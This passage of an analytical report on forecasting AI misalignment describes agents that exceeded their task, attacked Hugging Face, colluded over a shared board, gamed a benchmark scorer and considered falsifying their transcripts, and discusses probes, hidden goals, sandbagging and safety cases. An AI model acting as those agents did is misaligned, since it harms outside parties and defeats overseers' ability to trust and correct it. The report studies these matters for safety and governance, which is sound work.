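Because a probe can't detect a dormant goal, it may mainly flag the models in which the goal is active most often. Those models may hide more failures than the models with the goal that it misses. If so, the 30 percent figure, an average over all models with the goal, is too low for a flagged model.

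### Predicting behaviour directly from a reading

Forecasters can avoid some of these difficulties by leaving S out. If they have readings from many past models and know how each one later behaved, they can estimate P(O | R) directly, as people used barometers to predict storms before anyone understood the weather. They don't have to decide whether a reading reflects a goal, a habit or something we have no word for.

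Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, represent character traits such as sycophancy in a model's activations. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract a vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the average activation over responses that show the trait minus the average over responses that don't, the same arithmetic as for a simple truth probe. Developers can monitor a model's activations along the vector, or subtract a multiple of it from them to suppress the trait without retraining. Later work built ten vectors for the "Big Five" personality dimensions, one for each end of each dimension, and found that researchers could combine them by simple arithmetic.

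Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can change a model's character as a side effect. Chen and colleagues compared how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector, a direction in its internal activations associated with a character trait, with how much that trait changes in its behaviour. If the two are reliably related, a developer could use the shift to predict whether a newly fine-tuned model will flatter its users.

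But the developer could also put some questions to the model and grade the answers for flattery. A strong correlation between the shift and the trait doesn't show that the shift adds anything to this quiz. Suppose researchers have both scores for many fine-tuned models, each score has a correlation of r with the trait in later use, and the two scores have a correlation of c with each other. The best linear prediction from both scores then accounts for a share of the variance in later behaviour equal to

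2r² / (1 + c)

Suppose a quiz score and an internal measure each have a correlation of 0.8 with the behaviour being predicted. Either one alone then accounts for 64 percent of the variance in that behaviour. Using both raises this to only 67 percent if their correlation with each other is 0.9, but to 85 percent if it is 0.5. A study of an internal measure should therefore report how well the quiz and the measure predict behaviour, separately and together, on models that the researchers didn't use to fit the prediction.

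The quiz is probably hard to beat for ordinary traits in ordinary conversations, given how well Smolin and Wilder could predict the strongest models' decisions from a single stated probability. The internal measure has a better chance when the trait appears only in situations the quiz doesn't cover, when the model recognises the quiz as a test, or when the developer needs a warning before the model writes anything.

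Goodfire's probes for reward hacking seem to add something to monitoring the chain of thought, but a probe that fires while the model cheats detects what the model is already doing. To show that the probes can forecast cheating, Goodfire would need evidence that a score early in a task predicts cheating later in that task or in the next one. Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause runs in progress and to find broken or impossible training tasks, and only pausing runs depends on getting a warning in time. The company also says that rewarding a model for such hacks may push it towards a "cheater" persona that misbehaves more widely. Researchers could test this with a persona vector for cheating, provided they compared it with simply giving the model other chances to misbehave.

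### Knowing how a model gets its answers

An internal measure could be most useful where a model's past behaviour gives little guidance. In 2025, Huang and colleagues studied whether the internal causal mechanisms behind a model's answers can predict if the model will be correct on unfamiliar inputs.

Internal states might help predict behaviour when past behaviour does not. For example, two small networks could be trained on the same thousand sums, with the first memorising them and the second learning to add. Both would get all thousand right, so their answers would give no reason to expect different results on a new sum. Somebody who could see how each network produced its answers would expect the first to fail on the new sum and the second to succeed.

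*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a change during training called grokking. A network first memorises its training examples, so it does well on them but badly on new ones. If training continues, its performance on new examples can improve abruptly, sometimes until it is nearly perfect. The network's internal complexity rises during memorisation and often falls just as this improvement happens. Complexity therefore gives a clue to how the network will do on new examples that its accuracy on the training examples does not.

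A behavioural test could still work as well as inspecting the mechanism. If researchers hold back 100 sums and test the networks on them at the end, they will learn which network can add. Inspection has an advantage only when nobody can collect a fair sample of the new inputs beforehand, as with tasks that customers haven't thought of yet. Even then, a language model may have several mechanisms that can produce an answer (Beckmann and Queloz discuss such "parallel mechanisms"), so finding one at work on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee that it will determine the answer on unfamiliar ones.

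Bellot and colleagues' medical AI shows how an internal measure might help in the best case. The AI's past choices fit two world models, which would lead it to prescribe different treatments to patients taking a second drug. Bellot and colleagues call an agent strongly predictable in a new setting if observers can rule out every action except one, which they can't do here. A predictor that uses only the AI's past choices has to guess between the two models, so even a moderately accurate internal measure of which one the AI has would improve the forecast.

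Researchers usually validate an internal feature without testing how well it forecasts behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz list three properties that Anthropic's researchers checked for the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was sensitive, because it responded to the bridge in many forms, and specific, because only the bridge produced its strongest responses. It was also causally effective, because amplifying it changed the model's behaviour, but that result concerns a model under intervention. To use a feature in an audit, auditors would also need to know how well its ordinary activity predicts what the model does later without intervention.

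### From an act to a motive

People also reason in the opposite direction, from what an AI did to the goal that would explain it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an unusually good case for studying this because investigators could read what OpenAI's agents wrote as they worked.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, the benchmark of hacking challenges. To prove success on a task, an agent had to produce a "flag", a piece of data it was supposed to obtain by exploiting one specified vulnerability in a target program. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one. However, about 1,200 came to share an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

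An early report in The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the agents as breaking in to steal solutions to the benchmark, while Axios' early report, *Scoop* (2026), said they were looking for information they needed to complete it. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked.

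Their best evidence is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. An agent in that position gains much more from knowing how the scorer will judge it than from another copy of the answer. Cotra also told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, which would be surprising if they had wanted only the answers.

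Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents classify the reasons for joining that 100 of the attackers gave in their chains of thought. An attacker could give several reasons. The table lists five of the seven categories, with experiments that could help test each motive. Researchers would run these experiments on the same model in a simulated network.

| Reason for joining | Attackers, out of 100 | What should happen if this was the main motive |
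|---|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer | 97 | If agents can read the scorer's code, they stop attacking |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 | If agents can read the scorer's code, they still attack to get solutions |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 | If agents have already passed their tasks, they still seek access |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 | If the board stays but nobody gives assignments, far fewer join |
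| Helping other agents | 21 | If the other agents have all finished, far fewer join |

The seven categories total 367 reasons, nearly four per attacker. When the AI classifier had to pick one primary motive, it chose understanding or getting access to the scorer for about 60 attackers, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30. These motives are hard to separate, because another agent's transcript might contain both a solution and clues about how the scorer had treated it. "Mainly to understand the scorer" is therefore a reasonable summary, but finding solutions may also have been a major motive.

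Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. The AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and they often took on the point of view of the agent they were reading about. However, the reasons come from text the agents wrote while deciding what to do, which is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but they didn't seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning.

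### How a false belief changes the inferred motive

OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents expected. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag it had worked out. The mistake was understandable, since the benchmark's public code does penalise agents that first see the flag by an unintended route, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* notes.

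Someone who knew how OpenAI scored the tasks, but not what the agents believed, would see that the agents could already pass and had no test-related reason to attack anybody. That person would naturally conclude that the agents wanted something else, such as power or other people's data. But this conclusion rests only on the mistaken assumption that the agents knew they could already pass. Goals are hard to infer from behaviour, and in this case the agents' chains of thought showed what they were trying to do, which a log of their actions might not have.

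The agents' apparent generosity is also hard to interpret. Some volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing, to give the others information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues see substantial altruism towards peers in these volunteers' reasoning. But many of the volunteers believed they were "poisoned", meaning they had already seen a flag by an unintended route and the scorer would disqualify them. An agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by volunteering. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its utility might already be near zero. Another, which still expected to pass, deleted its experiment minutes before submitting its work because the experiment might have put its result at risk.

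These cases fit an agent that cares first about its own score and helps others when doing so requires little sacrifice. But the investigators didn't notice agents trying to get others to do their work for them, which a purely selfish agent might well try. One OpenAI researcher offered another explanation: the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Cases in which agents were confident of passing but gave up their chance anyway would be the most informative.

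The agents' transcripts also suggest indifference to what people wanted more than malice, though indifference was enough to produce the attack. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about tampering with their transcripts always considered it as a way to fool the automated scorer, and reasoning about deceiving humans was rare. However, a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

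About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the investigators couldn't run any of the experiments in the table on it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. One LessWrong comment complains that the investigators seem to have had no way to run such experiments, which transcripts alone can't replace. A separate comment argues that the high share of impossible tasks was a significant cause, since impossible tasks are known to produce cheating. The transcripts can't show how large a cause it was, because they come only from agents that used the message board. To find out, investigators would have to compare how often agents with possible and impossible tasks used the board, among all the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

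### What the attack implies about later behaviour

People usually infer a system's motive to predict what it will do next. Suppose OpenAI repairs the impossible tasks and tells its agents exactly how it will score them. Under the first hypothesis, the agents attack outside systems only when they see no other way to pass, and the chance of another attack in the next month falls to 1 percent. Under the second, they seek access to outside systems whenever they can, and the chance is 40 percent. Someone who gives the second hypothesis a probability of 10 percent should forecast about a 5 percent chance of an attack. If they raise the probability of the second hypothesis to 40 percent, their forecast should rise to about 17 percent.

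The classifier's 60 and 30 percent can't go into this calculation, because they are shares of agents, not probabilities of hypotheses about the model. But if copies of one model, mostly facing similar situations, had different primary motives, those motives were probably specific to particular runs more than they were standing goals of the model. The copies did share a readiness to go outside their assignment when they saw a use for it.

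The attack also shows how capability, opportunity and competing goals can raise P(O | S). Together the agents reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, so testing one agent at a time would have underestimated what they could do. Newcomers could then find an attack to join on the board, and more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active there at the time joined quickly. Respect for the limits of the task was a weak competing goal. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, and at least one refused to take part, but ethical concerns rarely made much difference to what the others did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

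None of this establishes how far such agents would go. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances and how their behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR had asked for investigations of the "motives" behind serious incidents and of how training and deployment produced them. A forecaster would want to know how the incidents were produced as much as the motives behind them, because the next model will come from a similar training process even if OpenAI never uses this one again.

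### Inferring the motive from the prediction

The inference about the Hugging Face attack is based on what the agents did, whereas a similar-sounding argument relies on behaviour that has only been predicted. Suppose someone predicts that a model will hide serious failures from its customers because it wants to hide them. As evidence that it wants to, they cite the predicted deception, saying that only a model with that goal would deceive its customers so badly.

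This argument is circular. It uses a predicted failure as evidence of the goal and the goal as the reason to predict the failure, with no independent evidence for either. Both links are sound, since a serious hidden failure would be strong evidence of the goal, and the goal would make such a failure much more probable.

Auditors can quickly overestimate the risk if they treat a predicted failure as an observed one. After the flag, they put S, the probability that the model has the goal, at 8.7 percent and O, the probability of a serious hidden failure, at 2.7 percent. If they observed such a failure, they should raise S to about 97 percent. If they raise it only because they have predicted a failure, and put the 97 percent back into the joining formula, O jumps to 29 percent. Repeating the process raises S above 99.9 percent and O to 30 percent, the same forecast they would make if they were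 certain the model had the goal. Yet they have still observed only the original flag, and more than nine out of ten models with such a flag don't have the goal.

Optimists can use the same circular reasoning in the other direction. They predict a month without a serious failure, treat this prediction as a sign that the model means well, and become more confident in the prediction. With these figures, the probability of S falls from 8.7 percent to 6.2 and then to 4.5. It changes more slowly than in the pessimistic case because a month without a failure is weaker evidence than a failure, but these numbers are no better justified than the 97 percent.

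To check an argument for this mistake, you can list everything that supports the claim about the motive and cross out whatever hasn't happened. In the Hugging Face case, the transcripts, the messages and the attack all remain. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for alien drives also passes, since it rests on an analogy with evolution and on recorded misbehaviour, whether or not those are convincing. A careless summary of it might fail by saying that a mature AI will turn on its operators because its drives are alien, and that its drives must be alien because it would turn on its operators. The only support that summary gives for alien drives is behaviour that hasn't happened.

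Interpretationists may miss the mistake more easily, because on their view saying that a system has a motive is close to saying how it would act. But a claim about how something would behave still needs support from what it has done or how it is made. We know a wine glass is fragile because we have seen others like it break and know something about glass.

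## How risk decisions use observations and forecasts

So far, this report has used "evidence" to mean anything that changes the probability of a claim. When a company's board, a regulator or a court decides what to do about an AI system, it usually also wants evidence that people with different interests can check and whose importance they can see. Researchers call such evidence legible.

How strongly evidence supports a claim can differ from how much it influences a decision. The probe's flag raised the odds that the model has a goal of hiding its failures by a factor of 95, but a board that has never heard of probes may ignore it. The same board might withdraw a chatbot at once after seeing a video of it insulting a customer, even if every chatbot does this occasionally and the board learns almost nothing new about this one from the video.

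### Proving that a model is misaligned, or that it isn't

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in April 2025 that people will take strong action against a misaligned AI only if the evidence rests at least partly on behaviour they can understand. He imagines a tool trained to honestly answer questions about a model's actions. The tool flags an action as having terrible consequences and being unlikely to be an accident, but nobody can see how the action would cause those consequences, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that this would persuade the people who matter, however well researchers had tested the tool. He also doubts that a deception probe would persuade them if it fired more often when a model got a fake chance to escape.

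This claim is about persuasion, and Greenblatt accepts that internal evidence can be useful in other ways. It can support one interpretation of a recorded act, for example that a model sabotaged research on purpose. Researchers can also use a probe that fires to decide where to look for behaviour that anyone would recognise as bad.

Doctors sometimes treat patients for abnormal electrical activity in the brain before any outward symptom appears, because long records connect such signals with illness. People might come to trust a probe in the same way. The records supporting that trust would consist of behaviour, so this is compatible with Greenblatt's view. But withdrawing a company's best product costs far more than most medical treatments, and the people who would lose money have a strong incentive to look for reasons to doubt the probe.

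Governments increasingly want developers to show that a model is free of dangerous properties. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. They compared the model access that each one seems to assume with the access outside testers get, which is mostly to outputs. They conclude that behavioural tests can't verify the absence of hidden objectives, however well testers run them, because a model that conceals an objective can produce the same test results as a model without one.

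They think behavioural tests are good enough for measuring bias or showing that a model has some capability. They also think that interpretability, the study of models' internals, is too immature to fill the gap alone. They therefore propose a voluntary pilot, in which a developer would support a specific claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe for the relevant property, with an AUROC of at least 0.95;
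- an experiment showing that the behaviour weakens when researchers disable particular components;
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or those components emerged during safety training.

An independent body would set the minimum results beforehand. Outside testers would try to reproduce the developer's results and publish what they found, whether or not they succeeded.

The pilot would probably help less with hidden objectives than with other problems. It requires claims that testers can check on their own examples, such as that a model refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. Nobody has such examples for an objective that a model never reveals, except in models where researchers planted one.

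Greenblatt disagrees with Seth and Sankarapu less than it seems. One well-documented act might be enough to convince people that a model is misaligned, which is Greenblatt's aim. Seth and Sankarapu want to establish that a model isn't misaligned, and no number of good acts can do that, because the model might behave well only when tested.

Sources differ over whether an institution could act on internal evidence that no behaviour confirms. Greenblatt expects people to reject such evidence when acting on it is expensive, while Seth and Sankarapu want institutions to agree on what would count as evidence before anyone knows the result. Agreeing in advance can work. Jurors accept DNA matches they can't check, partly because courts had already settled what a match shows. But laboratories have tested DNA matching on a huge number of known cases, and nobody has done anything comparable for probes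 that detect hidden goals.

### The threshold for acting

The auditors have a flag from the probe and must decide whether to delay the model's release. Suppose a delay would cost $1 million and would prevent a serious hidden failure that would otherwise cost $100 million. They should delay if

probability of the failure × loss > cost of the delay

which is the same as saying that the probability must exceed the cost divided by the loss, or 1 percent. Before the flag, their forecast of a serious hidden failure was 0.13 percent. That is an expected loss of $130,000, so they should release the model. After the flag the forecast is 2.7 percent, as calculated in the last section, and the expected loss is $2.7 million, so they should delay. Yet the model probably doesn't have the goal, since the probability that it does is still only 8.7 percent.

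It is reasonable to delay a flagged model even though it probably doesn't have the goal. Among 100,000 models, the probe would flag 1,094, of which 999 don't have the goal. Auditors who delayed a model only when it probably had the goal would release all 1,094. Delaying them all would cost about $1.1 billion and prevent about 30 failures, which would have cost about $3 billion.

The flag changes the decision because the threshold lies between the two forecasts. If a failure would cost $10 million, the threshold would be 10 percent, and the auditors should release the model with or without the flag. If a failure would cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.1 percent, and the forecast they had before running the probe would already have been high enough to justify delaying the release.

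A delay may not prevent the failure. If it works only a fraction r of the time, the threshold becomes

cost / (r × loss)

If r is one half, the threshold is 2 percent and the auditors should still delay the release. If r is one quarter, the threshold is 4 percent, and they should release the model or find a better precaution.

The decision also depends on how often models with the goal act on it, which the probe did not measure. If that rate is 3 percent instead of 30, the forecast after the flag falls below the threshold and the auditors should release the model. They could easily spend months improving the probe when this rate determines the decision.

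When auditors decide whether to delay the next release, a past failure matters only as evidence about later failures, because a delay can't undo the damage. A court deciding who should pay for that damage has to judge the past failure itself, and may reasonably want proof that the auditors don't need.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In some industries, companies must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and AI companies have recently begun to use it.

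In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It claimed that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which here means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. Because this is a claim about ability, DeepMind didn't have to show anything about the model's goals. Its argument had two steps:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in) and an ability to act covertly that matches the best humans.
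- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, judging by its poor performance on test tasks.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) describe how six outsiders each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the safety case. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural bias.

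Two researchers weighed the test results using confirmation theory, which involves the same comparison as a likelihood ratio but doesn't require numbers. They considered whether the tasks measured the right ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether it would do equally badly in real use. For both covert action and situational awareness, they found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the ability on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability in deployment.

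Suppose a model that lacks an ability fails tests for it 95 percent of the time. A model that would have the ability in real use might still fail 60 percent of the time, because the tests left out tools it would normally have or because it did badly on purpose. Failing the tests is then only weak evidence of inability, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, even if nobody disputes the scores.

Barrett and colleagues gave no likelihood ratios in the main text because they considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and the test results too dependent on one another. The main disputes were about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over. The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but reported that "the outputs were not directly useful".

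A verbal grade such as "weak" support can't settle the decision, because it might mean a likelihood ratio of 1.2 or of 3. If a company starts with a 2 percent probability that the model has the dangerous ability, and will accept at most 1 percent, a ratio of 3 is enough but 1.2 isn't. If the reviewers had made up a number, it would only have appeared to settle the decision. But they separated the tasks from deployment, which helps anyone who has to make the decision see which evidence is missing.

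Barrett and colleagues also challenged the first step of the argument by looking for severe harm that required little stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

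CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case concerned deliberate scheming. Still, if one bad change can do this much damage under ordinary oversight, a scheming model might need to get only one change past its overseers. DeepMind supported the contrary view mainly with a short comparison to human employees, whom oversight has usually stopped from sabotaging their company.

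Specialists in safety engineering object that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI developers tend to call a system safe because they can't find problems with it at deployment. Engineers call an aircraft safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the case. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case is used to approve what a company has already decided to do.

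The record of how developers trained a model has an advantage over test results as evidence, because a model that recognises tests can make its results look better but can't change the record. But the record may be hard to interpret, because people know much less about how a training decision affects a model's goals than engineers know about how a design decision affects an engine.

### The "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5

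Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It refers readers to the reasoning in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues for eight claims about the company's recent models. Four of the main claims show how Anthropic gets from observations to a forecast.

| What Anthropic claims | Kind of claim |
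|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A claim about ability |
| Severe misalignment that nobody knows about and that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely | Mainly an internal-state claim |
| The expected harm from known misalignment is low | A forecast based on recorded behaviour |
| Even if a model had unknown, pervasive misalignment, something would be somewhat likely to stop a catastrophe | A forecast about safeguards |

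*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence by whether it concerns a model's means, motive or opportunity. It lists interpretability results under motive, together with reward hacking and tests that tempt a model to misbehave. A deliberate catastrophe requires all three, so a developer can argue for safety by ruling out any one of them.

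The claim about covert capabilities also supports the claim about motive, because a clean audit is informative only if a misaligned model would have struggled to pass it. Anthropic relied on the same point in its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, where it wrote that it did not believe the model's deception capabilities "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence".

How much a passed audit lowers the odds of misalignment depends on how likely a misaligned model is to have strong covert capabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-meaning model passes an audit 98 percent of the time, a misaligned model with weak covert capabilities 10 percent of the time, and a misaligned model with strong ones 95 percent of the time. If a misaligned model has a 5 percent chance of having strong covert capabilities, a pass divides the odds of misalignment by about 7. If that chance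 is 50 percent, a pass divides them by less than 2.

Anthropic concludes that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, each of which it thinks supports only a weaker claim. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and also based on its alignment assessment of the new ones. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which researchers designed training to produce such misalignment, and also based on how Anthropic trained these particular models. Several modest lines of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they are independent. Experience with earlier models comes partly from similar assessments, so if those assessments miss a certain kind of misalignment, two of the four lines may be wrong for the same reason.

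Internal readings could strengthen the argument by providing evidence about the claim about motive and by showing how far to trust the behavioural tests. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and its internal readings from Opus 4.6 had detected such awareness when the model didn't mention it. But internal readings can't replace the forecasts about safeguards, because those concern what monitoring systems and people would do.

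Most of the new evidence about Opus 5.5 is behavioural. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the audit covers roughly 2,000 scenarios. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it had been given or to do things that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, also tested the model before its release.

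The best audit result so far did not improve the risk rating. In July, Anthropic described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as "very low". On 1 September, it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" with the release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, saying that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Three weeks later, it kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5.

It is sensible to give the incidents more weight than a high audit score. The incidents would have been unlikely if the risk had been as low as Anthropic thought, whereas a model that is good at recognising tests might also get a high score. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a further problem with Anthropic's earlier evaluations. The evaluating models came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

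A rating of "low" is too vague to use in the decision rule or to score as a forecast. If a loss would be a million times greater than the cost of a precaution, the threshold is one in a million, and people could reasonably call probabilities both above and below that "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi writes that such assessments in a later system card are "ultimately a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. He adds that this usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of the later model, Mythos 5.2, is still low. If Anthropic stated a probability range, even a wide one, outsiders could see how much a new incident had changed its estimate.

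### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

On this account, OpenAI acted on observations of the model's behaviour. It didn't need to establish that the model had a hidden goal, or why the model had exceeded its scope. But the tests were over, and the model's behaviour in them posed no threat to customers. OpenAI had a reason to hold the model back only if it forecast similar behaviour after release.

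The decision fits Greenblatt's view that behaviour persuades people to take expensive action, but it supports that view only weakly. The public doesn't know what other evidence OpenAI had, and the company had just been through several incidents that made this kind of behaviour look especially dangerous. If the same test results had come a year earlier, OpenAI might have released the model with a warning.

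### Whether policy may rest on forecasts

Companies can take precautions based on their own forecasts, but governments impose burdens on other people, who may want better reasons. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a critical post from January 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), argues that drastic action on AI needs rigorous scientific evidence. The post counts studies that have withstood wide scrutiny and replication, but not stories about how AI might take over or forecasting models whose assumptions come from their authors' intuitions.

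The critic compares such models to the budgets that city councillors draw up for a new railway. Supporters produce an optimistic version and opponents a pessimistic one, and either side can get the answer it wants by adjusting its estimate of how many people will switch from cars to trains. Another complaint is that people use evidence for one thing as evidence for another, for example by treating progress on coding benchmarks as proof of progress in every field.

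One respondent agrees that advocates of short timelines have often overstated how reliable their methods are, but argues that weaker evidence should still count for something. The respondent points out that keeping things as they are is also a decision, and may have no better evidence behind it. An investment that will return between 1 and 2 percent is more certain than one that will return between 0 and 10 percent, but may well have a lower expected return.

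Much of the disagreement comes from using "evidence" in two senses. The critic means evidence good enough for an institution to act on, while the respondent means anything that should affect a probability. The critic replies that without a minimum standard people could claim evidence for anything, as creationists do when they cite the existence of life. Likelihood ratios partly answer this objection, since an observation with a ratio close to 1 should barely change a probability. But people have to estimate those ratios, and those who want a railway built will estimate them generously. Institutions therefore have good reason to set standards that individuals don't need when forming their own beliefs.

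Another participant suggests discounting uncertain estimates heavily. On the proposed rule of thumb, if one cause is 10 times more certain than another, we should give the less certain one 100 times less weight. There is sound mathematics behind some discount, because the option that looks best out of many is likely to be one whose value we have overestimated. In the standard model, the true values of the options vary around an average with standard deviation τ, and our estimates have errors with standard deviation σ. The best guess keeps only a share of each estimate's distance from that average, equal to

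τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Making the errors 10 times larger reduces this share by a factor of about 100 only when the errors are already much larger than the real differences between options. If τ is 1 and the errors are 0.1 for one cause and 1 for the other, the shares are 99 and 50 percent, which differ by a factor of 2. A government should therefore adjust an uncertain forecast towards the typical value before comparing it with the threshold, and the size of the adjustment should depend on how much real risks vary.

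Others defend acting directly on modelled risk. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by a group of experts for the state's governor in 2025, says that evidence-based policy can draw on prediction, modelling and simulation as well as observed harms. It notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in the same year that governments that demand too much evidence before regulating AI will neglect some risks altogether. They recommend starting with policies that produce more evidence.

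The nuclear example shows that a forecast can be good enough to act on before any harm occurs, but it makes forecasts about AI look more reliable than they are. Physicists could use a well-tested theory to calculate what a bomb would do, and nobody has such a theory of what goals advanced AI systems will have. Waiting for clear cases, as the critic demands, works well for harms that start small and that people can undo, because the early cases supply the evidence. If the first clear case is a catastrophe, the evidence comes too late to prevent it.

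Chappell (2026) says in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that he often can't tell whether philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. Those who hold the first view dispute the probability used in the decision rule. Those who hold the second must think the loss is too small, the precaution too expensive or ineffective, or the rule itself wrong. The critic on the forum makes both kinds of objection, calling existential risk from AI an extraordinary claim and most measures against it ineffective. Better evidence about AI systems might settle the dispute about probability without affecting the other objections.

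The rule also explains why people who disagree about the probability can agree on some policies. The critic does not object to preparing for hypothetical AI threats as part of a country's general emergency planning, as Finland does, because this costs little and would help in many kinds of crisis. If a measure costs a hundredth as much as a ban and is equally likely to prevent the harm, a hundredth of the probability is enough to justify it.

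Several laws already require companies to provide forecasts. According to Delaney and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The laws set no minimum standard for the plans and leave companies a lot of discretion over what to include. The respondent on the forum would also require independent audits of the largest models. Such an audit is worth paying for only if its results could change what the company or the government does next.
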